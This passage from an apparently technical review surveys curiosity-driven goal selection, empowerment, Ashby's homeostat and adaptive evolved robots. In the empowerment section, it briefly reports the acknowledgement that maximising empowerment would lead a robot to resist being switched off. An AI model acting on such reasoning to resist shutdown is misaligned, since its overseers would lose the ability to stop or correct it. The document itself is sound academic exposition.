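where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, z_g might be a target position for a red block, and R_g might return 1 if the block ends up within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise. A goal can also be an image to reproduce or a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer".

The agent then repeats a loop:

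1. Observe the current situation.
2. Sample a goal from the set it can represent.
3. Act, using a policy that takes both the situation and the goal as input.
4. Store the attempt and score it with R_g.
5. Rescore the attempt as if it had been aimed at other goals.
6. Update the policy, the set of goals, the success functions and the sampling rule.

The rescoring step greatly reduces the practice the arm needs. If the arm tries to push the block into a corner but leaves it in the middle of the table, the failed attempt is still a successful example of how to push a block to the middle.

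Few agents learn every part of this loop. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, but in most of the systems they survey, engineers defined the possible goals and the tests for success in advance. Other agents build their set of goals from situations they have already met, which limits how new those goals can be. The IMAGINE algorithm creates newer goals by recombining words. For example, an agent that knows "grow a red plant" and "pick up a blue cup" could set itself the goal of growing a blue plant.

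Recombination can produce a lot of novelty. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of cooking, where each new dish can become an ingredient in another. Milk becomes yogurt, for example, and yogurt becomes a marinade. But they point out that such novelty stays within a fixed space of problems, whereas life has also changed the space itself, as when animals moved from the sea onto land. IMAGINE has a similar limit, because it can only set goals that it has words for.

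### Practising where progress is fastest

Some goals are trivial and others are impossible, so an agent that samples at random wastes most of its time. A better rule is to follow learning progress, the recent change in the agent's own success rate. Suppose the robot arm compares its failures over an earlier batch of attempts with those over a recent one:

| Goal | Failure rate before | Failure rate now | Learning progress |
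|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stack six blocks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The arm should practise stacking two blocks, because it can already push and practice at stacking six isn't helping yet. Designers usually also have the agent choose some of its goals at random. If it does this 20 per cent of the time, the arm spends about 87 per cent of its attempts on stacking two blocks and nearly 7 per cent on each of the other two goals. It needs those occasional attempts because stacking six may become learnable once it can stack two.

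Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. If the arm's failure rate at pushing rose from 0.05 to 0.25, pushing would get as much practice as stacking two blocks, and the arm would recover a skill it was losing.

An alternative rule picks goals of intermediate difficulty, at which the agent succeeds about half the time. Colas and colleagues point out that this rule can select goals whose outcomes depend on chance. An agent guessing coin tosses will succeed half the time but never improve. Its true learning progress is zero, but measuring that takes many guesses. Success rates in two batches of 20 guesses differ by 0.125 on average through luck alone, which could be mistaken for progress.

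### Novelty and the noisy television

A seemingly simpler way to make an agent curious is to reward novelty, with a bonus whenever the agent reaches a state it has not seen or fails to predict what it observes next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains that such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every frame is new and unpredictable and so the bonus never runs out. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a curious agent a noisy television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

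The agent is confusing ignorance, which more data would reduce, with randomness, which no amount of data would reduce. Hou and colleagues' remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions:

reward = (expected log error before the last update) − (log error now).

Suppose the agent's prediction error in an unfamiliar corridor has just halved from 0.5 to 0.25, while its error in front of the television remains at 4. An agent that seeks error gets 4 from the television and 0.25 from the corridor, so it watches television. Under the improvement rule, the agent gets ln 2, or about 0.69, from the corridor and nothing on average from the television.

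Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the agent's model has learned nothing. Comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, so a second network estimates the earlier error. In their experiments, agents with this reward explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with rival bonuses.

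People seem to work in a similar way. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites recent research suggesting that people are motivated more by how fast uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself. The mice fit this account less well, since they kept seeking variable stimulation after they had learned the pattern. Animals may seek variety as well as learning, in which case random noise could hold a mouse's attention for some time even if there was nothing to learn from it.

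### Predicting progress on 25,000 goals

Learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. In the main experiment of *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts. Testing each goal just 20 times would have used every attempt, so they trained the agent to predict its own progress.

The agent acted in Little-Zoo, a text world where it could pick up objects, use water to grow plants, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Each goal combined an instruction with a set of available objects. About 80 per cent of goals were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water, and nobody told the agent which. Only 0.1 per cent, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, so an agent that sampled goals uniformly would rarely try one.

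The agent used a small language model with 248 million parameters. One copy learned to act. Another copy read the text of a goal g and learned to predict C(g), the probability that the agent would succeed. The estimate of learning progress was then

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

where the earlier value came from a saved version of the predictor. Because the model places goals with similar meanings close together, success at growing one plant also raised its estimates for other plants.

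Over eight training runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach at least 90 per cent success in every category; uniform sampling and a version that tracked each goal separately fell short. A method that used categories supplied by experts learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could quickly ignore. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for the expert categories. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

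These results are good evidence that an agent can choose well among a large number of goals. They don't show that it can invent goals, because the researchers wrote Little-Zoo's instructions and its tests for success.

### Thirty hours without a task

Language models can also propose their own goals. In 2023, an agent called Voyager explored the game Minecraft by asking a language model for its next task and saving the programs that worked. Voyager's prompt included an instruction to generate tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent does when its prompt doesn't mention tasks.

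In one experiment, thirteen copies of an agent, built on the coding assistant Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on a simulated island. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program reset the island and cleared the agent's context, so only the notes in its files carried over.

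The agents climbed, built towers, laid out pictures in cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One of them celebrated a 50-cycle juggling record, then checked its timings, realised that the cube had never really flown, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. In Colas and colleagues' terms, it had revised its own R_g. Another agent made a new picture on the ground almost every hour. It never climbed a platform, because it had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless.

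Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tests and compared them with thirteen identical agents that had never seen the island:

| Test | After 30 hours | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto it from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
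| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. The researchers tested this by editing them. The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Erasing a false belief about how to stack blocks made another agent's towers taller. Six agents had also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, a rule that a coding model had added when it wrote the simulator, without the researchers knowing.

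The study shows that an agent can learn useful things from activities it chooses itself. The comparison agents had no practice, so the study doesn't establish that agents learn more this way than they would from 30 hours of assigned practice.

It is also unclear how spontaneous the activity was. The main prompt described the agent as curious and easily bored. Five further agents without that description took up a similar range of activities, but they still had a notes template that suggested recording hypotheses and what would refute them. Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Activity also depended on the model. Agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did much less, and only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower.

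### Empowerment

Instead of pursuing particular goals, an agent can try to keep its options open. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions could have on what it senses next. In state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

A is the agent's action, S′ is its next sensor reading, and H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The mutual information I is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next reading. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all probability distributions over the agent's actions, so it measures how much the agent could influence its next reading, regardless of what it actually does.

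If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A robot that can stay put or move in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in the middle of a room. At the end of a corridor it can only stay or go back, which gives 1 bit. With a flat battery it has 0 bits, because every command has the same result. Static on a television does not increase empowerment, because it is equally unpredictable whatever the robot does.

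In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment suits agents whose existence is precarious. Such an agent has to act to get energy and materials, so it has to keep its ability to act. Zero empowerment therefore marks the edge of its viability zone. A battery reading is a less complete guide, because switching off a robot brings its empowerment to zero even when its battery is full. Maintaining empowerment also means maintaining the capacity to maintain it, which Guckelsberger and Salge compare to the way a living system keeps its own organisation constant.

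Empowerment also gives an agent a reason to avoid dangers it has never experienced. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent near the edge is more likely to fall and lose all its options, so its empowerment is higher in the middle. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment sustained themselves under severe energy shortages. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that the same reasoning would lead a robot to resist being switched off.

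They also concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious. A robot plugged into the mains can have plenty of empowerment without its existence being at risk. This makes it hard to accept their stronger claim that any system which keeps its empowerment above zero thereby sustains its own organisation. The robot meets that condition, but the power company and the repair shop sustain its organisation.

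Nor does empowerment get the well-fed robot to do anything interesting. A robot that wants as many options as possible can drive to the middle of the room and stay there. Skill-discovery methods get around this by applying the idea to whole patterns of behaviour. The agent receives a randomly chosen skill number Z and earns a reward if an observer network can work out the number from the states S that it visits. This maximises

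I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

The value is 3 bits when there are eight equally likely skills and the network can always tell them apart. The agent has to behave in eight recognisably different ways to reach this value.

There is some evidence that animals explore like this. Kutscher and colleagues trained agents in a simulated fruit fly's body with 20 different intrinsic rewards, including curiosity, variety of experience and several forms of empowerment. They compared the agents with real flies that walked on a ball in darkness with their heads held still. In those flies, a difference in activity between the two halves of the brain weakly predicts which way the fly will turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

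The skill-discovery method DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") gave the best combined match to the flies' behaviour and to this early signal. The skills it learned also differed from one another much as individual flies do. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that flies may differ because a varied population covers more ground. Turning left or right in the dark is a small part of what flies do, and other rewards might fit the rest of their behaviour better.

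### Whether needs alone are enough

Designers who want a curious agent usually give it a separate reward for novelty. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object that this amounts to writing "novelty is good" into the program. They would prefer curiosity to develop from the need to stay alive.

The best evidence that bodily needs alone can produce varied skills comes from *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, which tested an agent in Crafter, a survival game that researchers use to study learning agents. The agent's only reward came from keeping its body in balance, yet it learned to attack enemies and build shelters as well as find food and collect water. These skills were worth learning because the world was dangerous and the agent's needs kept returning, so we can infer little from this result about what the agent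 would do in a safe place with plenty of food.

Horibe and Yoshida's proposal might cover that case. They would give a homeostatic agent a network with a running memory of its observations, actions and rewards, so that it can learn within a single lifetime. If each of a robot's training lives starts in an unfamiliar house, a robot that looks around while its battery is full will know where the charger is when it needs it, so training should favour looking around. Curiosity would then be a learned strategy for survival. Horibe and Yoshida report no experiments testing this hypothesis. The hypothesis also suggests that exploration should fade in a house the robot knows well, unless its training has taught it that houses change.

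*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) argues that signals such as hunger are insufficient for a self-driven household agent, because they are mainly reactive and cannot settle a conflict between, say, achievement and pleasure. It instead gives the agent seven values, weighted according to its assigned personality. The objection that such signals are reactive is too strong, since drive-based agents can learn to act before a deficit appears. The objection about conflicts is better, because once an agent's charge and temperature are at their setpoints, it has no basis in those needs for choosing between studying and relaxing.

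*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) takes a middle position by giving a robot three needs: hunger, thirst and curiosity. The robot plays when curiosity is the most urgent. This is a crude but effective way to prevent idleness, because the need to play returns just as hunger does. The robot would still need something like learning progress to decide what to play with.

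Part of the disagreement is about timescale. Colas and colleagues note that human skill discovery serves no specific future task, but evolved through a process that favoured reproduction. Curiosity could therefore be a separate drive in each animal even if it evolved because it helped animals survive. For engineers, a separate drive is safer for now, because it has produced exploration in many experiments. One could test the alternative directly by removing the enemies from Crafter, supplying unlimited food and water, and seeing whether a purely homeostatic agent keeps learning.

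### Whose goals these are

An autotelic agent picks its own goals, but its designers usually supply the goals it can pick from and always supply some rule for picking. If they replaced a rule that favors learning progress with one that favors blue objects, the agent would pursue blue objects just as persistently. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts this limit. It describes a language-model agent that sets its own tasks and is meant to appear to choose its own goals, within bounds set by the program and the prompt.

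Even an instruction to choose freely can steer an agent. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world for language-model agents, the default prompt says the agents have "no set goal" and then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. The researchers also ran the world without this text, and with a version that encouraged invention. Comparing these runs helps show how much of the behaviour comes from the prompt.

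Even without a prompt, training influences an agent's goals. The island agents played at bowling and basketball, which they can only have learned about from human writing. That doesn't disqualify their goals, since children also learn games from other people. The more serious problem is that the games met no need. An agent would have lost nothing by stopping, so these agents were inventive but not autonomous.

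*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, intrinsic rewards and self-generated goals make an agent's standards of success less dependent on its designers, but no system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation (the fourth grade of goal). Horibe and Yoshida's mortal agent would come closer if it worked, because its curiosity would serve its survival, although a designer would still have decided what counts as death. OpenLife's agents are another partial case, since they can run out of money while pursuing their self-directed projects.

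## Reorganising behaviour when the body or the world changes

An agent can have the right goal and still do the wrong thing because its body or surroundings have changed. Suppose a mechanic accidentally swaps the connections to a robot's left and right wheels. When the battery runs low, the robot sets off for its charger, but every steering correction now takes it further off course. Without being told how, it has to find a new connection between what it senses and what it does.

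Some animals can recover from this kind of change. *Design for a Brain* describes an experiment in which Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in each other's place. The muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards, but once the wound had healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. Sperry later crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The arm's movements were grossly uncoordinated at first, but they improved until the monkey moved around more or less normally.

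Ashby pointed out that the muscles, like the outside world, are part of the cerebral cortex's surroundings. Crossing the muscles of a monkey's arm has much the same effect as rebuilding a box so that the monkey has to push its lever instead of pulling it. A single mechanism might therefore cope with changes in both the body and the world.

### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat to test such a mechanism. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. The unit converted this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position and sent it to the other three units, where it pushed on their magnets. Each unit's magnet therefore moved in response to the other three, and this movement changed the current the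 unit sent back to them.

If xⱼ is the deviation of magnet j, the push on magnet i was roughly

w₁ᵢx₁ + w₂ᵢx₂ + w₃ᵢx₃ + w₄ᵢx₄.

The sign of each w gives the direction of the push, and the size of w gives its strength. With some sets of values, the magnets settled in the centre and resisted being moved, while with others they moved away from the centre faster and faster.

The machine was unusual because each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position gave the unit's connections different values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, its switch moved to the next position, and it kept moving every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches together offered 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and they moved through them in a way that didn't depend on which would help.

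Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ultrastable system changes its own organisation whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing when it reaches an arrangement that keeps the variable inside them. An ordinary thermostat can correct the temperature of a water bath, but an ultrastable one could also correct its own behaviour if somebody wired it backwards.

In one demonstration, Ashby connected only two units. A switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand. The machine began in a stable state, and then Ashby reversed the hand-controlled connection:

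| Stage | When 2 moves up, it pushes 1 | When 1 moves up, it pushes 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | Up | Down | A disturbance dies away |
| After the reversal | Up | Up | Both magnets run away |
| After the switch moves | Down | Up | A disturbance dies away |

In the first row, a movement of magnet 2 comes back to it as a push in the opposite direction, which is negative feedback. The reversal turned this into positive feedback, so the magnets swung past their limits and the switch on unit 1 moved. Its next position happened to reverse the other connection, which restored negative feedback without repairing the original fault. When Ashby reversed the hand-controlled connection again, the switch had to move three times before the magnets settled.

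Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps backwards, it will respond to a small roll by increasing the roll, and will go on doing so to the end. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the deviation triggered its switches. (The passengers would have to hope that it found a good setting before the ground arrived.)

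The designer of an ultrastable system also has much less to specify. To stabilise an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables, an engineer has to set at least a thousand parameters correctly. Ashby counted about six things to specify for an ultrastable system of any size, such as where the triggering limits lie, because the rest is repetition. This also appealed to him as a biologist, since the higher animals have far too few genes to specify every connection in the brain.

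### Who controls the target

An ultrastable machine will find its own way to keep a variable within limits, but somebody else can decide which outside values those limits correspond to. Suppose the machine keeps an incoming signal between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts an outside quantity a into the signal 5a − 20. The machine will reorganise itself until a stays between 4 and 6. If an engineer changes the sensor so that it sends 5a + 5, the same machine will reorganise itself until a stays between −1 and 1.

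Ashby also trained the homeostat by punishment. He wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way whenever he moved magnet 1. If it did not, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which made the switches change. The machine gave the wrong response twice, then gave the right one and repeated it in the tests that followed. The training worked because Ashby had become part of the machine's feedback.

The homeostat is therefore adaptive but not autonomous, because it does not set its own limits, and whoever controls its sensors or punishments also controls its goals.

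### What random trials cannot do

In Ashby's account of trial and error, an organism makes trials only while something irritates it. Each trial lasts for a while, and the next one is merely different, with no tendency to be better. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation. Ashby used the single-celled *Stentor* as an example, although it tends to try mild responses first, so its trials are not in random order.

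Ashby argued that some of the method's weaknesses made the homeostat a better model of a brain, because animals fail in the same situations. If the triggering limits are in the wrong place, the machine does nothing while it comes to harm. Animals are similarly defenceless against a tasteless poison. Ashby also cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove.

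A machine that changes settings too quickly also abandons good ones before they have had time to work, while one that changes too slowly may be seriously damaged by a bad one. Sudden dangers are a bigger problem, because the homeostat reacts only after something has gone out of bounds. If some position of the magnets released a powerful spring, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position until the spring was already pulling. A household robot that worked the same way would do nothing to avoid a staircase until it was already falling.

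Other failures can't be excused in this way. The homeostat does not improve gradually, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. The homeostat also has to adapt from scratch when it returns to an earlier environment after adapting to a different one. Artificial neural networks have a related problem with forgetting.

### Why getting everything right at once takes too long

The most serious weakness is speed. Ashby asked how long a system has to wait for all its variables to become stable, if each has a probability p of becoming stable in any one trial. The answer depends on whether the system can keep a partial success. With 20 variables and even odds for each, the average waits are:

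| How the variables come right | Formula | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same trial | 1/pᴺ | 1,048,576 |
| One after another, keeping each success | N/p | 40 |
| All separately, side by side | Of the order of 1/p | About 6 |

Tossing coins gives the same numbers. Somebody who throws 20 coins at once and wants 20 heads will need about a million throws. Somebody who tosses one coin until it lands heads, puts it down and picks up the next will need about 40 tosses. (The formula 1/p is a rough estimate for the side-by-side case. It gives 2, but the slowest of 20 coins takes longer than the average one.)

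Ashby's example had a thousand variables, with one trial per second. Waiting for all of them to be right at the same time would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, while getting them right one after another would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes (the book's figure of 8 minutes appears to be a slip).

The same arithmetic applies to a system that needs one setting for many environments. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any one environment, and the system takes a second on average to find a setting that suits one. It would then take about a minute and a half to find one that suits all three of three environments, and over three billion centuries to find one that suits all of twenty.

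An engineer should divide an adaptive machine into parts that can each adapt separately and keep the adaptations that work. But if the parts are completely separate, what one learns is not available to the others. Ashby describes a sea anemone experiment in which the tentacles on one side of the mouth were offered meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice, alternately. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted only the meat. When the experimenter moved to the other side of the mouth, the anemone accepted the paper again and had to relearn to reject it.

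Separate parts also cannot coordinate. In the robot with two needs, driving harder gets it to the charger sooner but heats the motor, so a part that regulated only the battery could ruin the motor. Ashby wanted an intermediate arrangement in which parts interact only when their tasks are related. A learner driver who changes gear may swerve towards the pavement, while an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering. Ashby proposed that a brain achieves this with variables that stay constant for much of the time. A variable that is not changing cannot pass on a disturbance, so the parts it links are separate while it stays constant and connected again when it changes.

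Ashby's calculation assumes blind trials that either succeed completely or fail. Most neural networks today learn from a graded error, which indicates which way to adjust each connection, so they can improve a huge number of connections together without waiting for all of them to be correct by chance. Ashby's numbers still matter when an agent can detect only that something has gone wrong, as is often the case for a robot after an accident.

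### Light-seeking robots with left and right swapped

Ashby imagined a homeostat that could move about and look for bright places. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, showed in simulation that the classic design can keep a robot within range of a lamp, and explored a physical version that can move in two directions and turn. Most work since Ashby, however, has replaced his magnets with neural networks.

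In 2000, Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, applied ultrastability to simulated robots that approach lights. Each robot had a network of artificial neurons whose activity changes continuously. In networks of this kind, neuron j has an internal state yⱼ and a firing rate zⱼ between 0 and 1:

τⱼ dyⱼ/dt = −yⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼzᵢ + Iⱼ

zⱼ = 1/(1 + e^−(yⱼ + bⱼ)).

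Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, Iⱼ is the input from the sensors, τⱼ sets how quickly neuron j responds, and bⱼ sets how easily it fires. The neurons acted on one another as the homeostat's magnets did.

Each neuron also had limits on its firing rate. While it stayed within them, its incoming connections did not change. When it fired too much or too little, the connections changed until its activity returned to the permitted range. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give the rule for a later network of this type as

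change in wᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ zᵢ p(zⱼ),

where p is zero inside the limits, and ηᵢⱼ is a constant that evolution sets for each connection. This is gentler than a stepping switch, because it alters a connection a little at a time and in a direction that tends to bring the neuron back. It is also local, as each neuron responds to its own activity.

Di Paolo set the connections with an evolutionary algorithm rather than by hand. Over many generations, the algorithm selected robots that approached a long series of lights while their neurons stayed within their limits. This process did not prepare the robots for a change in their own sensors.

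Di Paolo then swapped each robot's left and right vision. A light on the left now registered on the right, so the robot turned right and drove away from it. In most cases, this failure pushed neurons outside their limits, which triggered changes in their connections. After long periods of driving the wrong way, robots began to approach lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

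The robots had never been selected for their ability to recover. They recovered because selection had favoured robots in which the connections that kept the neurons within their limits also took the robot to the light. This is good evidence that ultrastability can work in a moving agent with a neural network, but the method was slow and unreliable. Only some of the evolved robots could recover, and a real robot that spent so long driving away from its charger would probably have run out of power. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary.

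### Stable neurons in a lost robot

The repair mechanism starts only if failure disturbs the neurons, and in some evolved robots failure did not disturb them. After the swap, such a robot could drive steadily away from the light while all its neurons stayed within their limits, so its network did not change and the robot never recovered.

The selection criteria allowed this because they rewarded robots for having stable neurons while approaching lights, but included no test of whether the neurons became unstable when the robots failed. A robot whose neurons were stable under all conditions could therefore score as well as one whose neurons became unstable on failure.

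Artificial evolution often finds such a shortcut. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a robot had to find a hidden goal. A light stood next to the goal in half the tests and far from it in the other half. A robot could have learned from its first attempt which case it was in. But when the score counted only how often robots found the goal after the first trial, evolution produced robots that ignored the light and always turned the same way, which worked half the time. Learning evolved only after the researchers gave extra credit for approaching the light in the early generations. Designers who want a robot to depend less on them may have to choose more carefully what they select for.

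An extended homeostatic design, from 2008, made failure part of the selection test. Its simulated robots had four light sensors, two motors and eight neurons, each connected to all the others. Every trial began with random connection strengths, so a robot had to organise its own network before it could do anything useful. Half the trials took place with lights and half in complete darkness. The score was

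½ × (time near lights) × (neurons within limits, in the light) + ½ × (average time near lights) × (neurons outside limits, in the dark),

with each quantity expressed as a share between 0 and 1. To do well, a robot now needed neurons that were stable when it reached lights and unstable when it sensed none.

The designers made this easier by lowering the level a neuron's state falls to without input. A neuron that received no input would fire at 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7 per cent, of its maximum rate, which would normally be below its lower limit. They also prevented connections from getting stuck at their greatest strength by making each connection's strength proportional to sin(w), where w is its adjustable weight. If w kept growing, the strength would rise, fall and change sign. The network could therefore keep producing new behaviour for as long as the neurons remained outside their limits.

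The researchers evolved robots for 4,000 generations in ten separate runs of each design. The simpler designs levelled off at scores of about 0.2 and 0.3, and the extended design did much better. The researchers then took the best robot from each run, let it adapt to its random connections, and swapped its sensors. They counted a robot as recovered if it approached at least ten lights in a row by the 300th light. All the robots with the extended design had a high probability of recovering. They could also adapt again after the sensors were swapped back, which the original robots had not done.

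This removes much of the weakness, but only for failures that leave the robot without light. A robot that circled a lamp at a distance might still receive enough light to keep its neurons stable, so nothing would trigger a change in its behaviour. The general problem is to choose an internal signal that leaves its normal range whenever the behaviour fails. Hunger partly solves this problem in animals, because an animal that fails to reach food stays hungry.

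Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, argues that how well such systems adapt depends on the variety of responses they can produce, which fits the benefit of the sine function. Williams also argues that a system suffers "organisation death" when a loss of homeostasis changes its parameters, since it does not survive in its current form. This is a problem for the view that an agent has to preserve its own organisation, because an ultrastable machine protects its essential variables by giving up the organisation it had. The problem is smaller if only some of the agent's connections change, as in a monkey that learns to use a rewired arm.

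### A built-in instructor and a changing preference

The same kind of plasticity can also change what an agent pursues. Di Paolo and Iizuka compared two simulated agents that each switch between two targets, to find out whether the switching could count as autonomous.

Researchers evolved agents that move left and right below falling shapes, catching circles when an external signal is 0 and diamonds when it is 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the signal with a circuit of two neurons that oscillates until a shape comes into view. The circuit then settles at a high or low level, depending on where it is in its cycle, and the rest of the network responds to this level as it did to the external signal. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, and might seem capricious to an observer.

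Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this is autonomy. They point out that the circuit could sit in another room and send its instructions by radio, which would make it a remote control, and they argue that moving it inside the agent changes nothing important. In their view, autonomy is a property of how a whole system is organised, so an engineer cannot add it as a module that chooses goals.

The other agent moves on a flat surface with two lights, A and B. Each neuron has two permitted ranges of activity, one for each light. Evolution selected agents that keep their neurons in the A ranges while approaching light A and in the B ranges while approaching light B. If a neuron leaves both ranges, its connections change. No part of the network stores a preference or issues an instruction.

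When the researchers presented both lights 100 times in new positions, the agent approached B for about the first 25 presentations, then A for about 35, and then switched again. To find out how firm these preferences were, they returned the agent to its state at various points in the sequence and moved the lights:

| Point in the sequence | Where the agent went |
|---|---|
| 20th presentation | To B from practically every arrangement of the lights |
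| 25th | To A or B, depending on the arrangement |
| 50th | To A from all but a few arrangements |
| 95th | To A or B, depending on the arrangement |

At the 20th and 50th presentations, the agent ignored the wrong light even when it was directly in front. Between those presentations, its surroundings could affect which light it chose. The researchers also swapped the two lights while the agent was on its way to A. If the agent was still far away, it turned and followed A to its new place, but if it was already close, it carried on to the light in front of it, which was now B.

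Di Paolo and Iizuka see this alternation between commitment and openness as typical of autonomous behaviour. Somebody absorbed in reading ignores a car horn, but if they hear it between two tasks, they may go to the window and notice that the garden needs work. Evolved robots seldom have such periods of openness. Selection favours robots that ignore distractions, and these robots tend to hover around a target once they reach it.

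In the preference agent, approaching a light affects the neurons' activity, which may change the connections that produce the next choice. In the other agent, what happens after a choice cannot alter the wiring of the instructing circuit. This difference distinguishes the two agents better than the remote-control argument does, because an engineer with a good enough radio link could also calculate the preference agent's plasticity in another room.

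But neither agent gains anything from its choice. The lights supply nothing that the preference agent needs, and it would still exist if it approached neither. Di Paolo and Iizuka acknowledge that its permitted ranges are fixed and rather arbitrary, and that light matters to it only because of how it evolved. They conclude that the agent is not yet autonomous. It reaches grade 3 at most on the four-grade scale, because its designers fixed the limits that its behaviour serves.

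### Recovering from damage with a stored repertoire

A robot with a broken leg has to recover without thousands of random trials. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues showed how to do most of the searching before the damage occurs. They used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a repertoire of about 13,000 ways to walk. To keep the repertoire varied, they sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest gait they found for each pattern, including patterns that hardly used a particular leg.

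After damage, the real robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and revises its predictions for the others. If we ignore measurement noise, the prediction for gait x after one trial of gait t is

new prediction for x = old prediction for x + similarity(x, t) × (measured speed of t − old prediction for t).

Suppose the repertoire contains these three gaits, and the robot tries gait 1 first:

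| Gait | Predicted speed | Similarity to gait 1 | Prediction after trying gait 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m/s | 1 | 0.10 m/s (measured) |
| 2 | 0.29 m/s | 0.9 | 0.11 m/s |
| 3 | 0.25 m/s | 0.1 | 0.23 m/s |

Gait 1 has turned out much slower than expected, probably because it relies on the broken leg. Gait 2 is likely to have the same problem, so the robot tries gait 3 next. It also gives some extra weight to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops searching when the best speed it has measured is at least 90 per cent of the best speed it predicts for any gait. Cully and colleagues' robot learned to compensate for its injuries in less than two minutes, without having to identify which part had broken.

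This avoids the problem in Ashby's arithmetic in two ways. Every entry in the repertoire is a complete, coordinated way to walk, so the robot does not have to get 20 settings right at once by chance. Each trial also provides information about many other gaits, whereas a failed trial on the homeostat showed only that the latest setting did not work. However, the method requires a long computation in advance, and the robot cannot recover if no gait in its repertoire suits the damage. Its designers also set the goal of its adaptation by choosing walking speed as the measure of success.

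Another method, which needs no search, is to train a walking policy in simulation under many randomly altered conditions, such as heavy loads, slippery floors and weak motors. A second network learns to estimate the current conditions from the robot's latest movements, and the policy adjusts its steps to match. Ashish Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this on a four-legged robot in 2021. The robot adapts within a fraction of a second, much faster than by trying out gaits, but the method is dependable only for changes similar to those in training.

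According to Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, robots remain largely confined to industry and other highly controlled environments because they cannot deal with the unexpected situations of the open world. Baldini argues that they would operate better if they could adjust their own behaviour.

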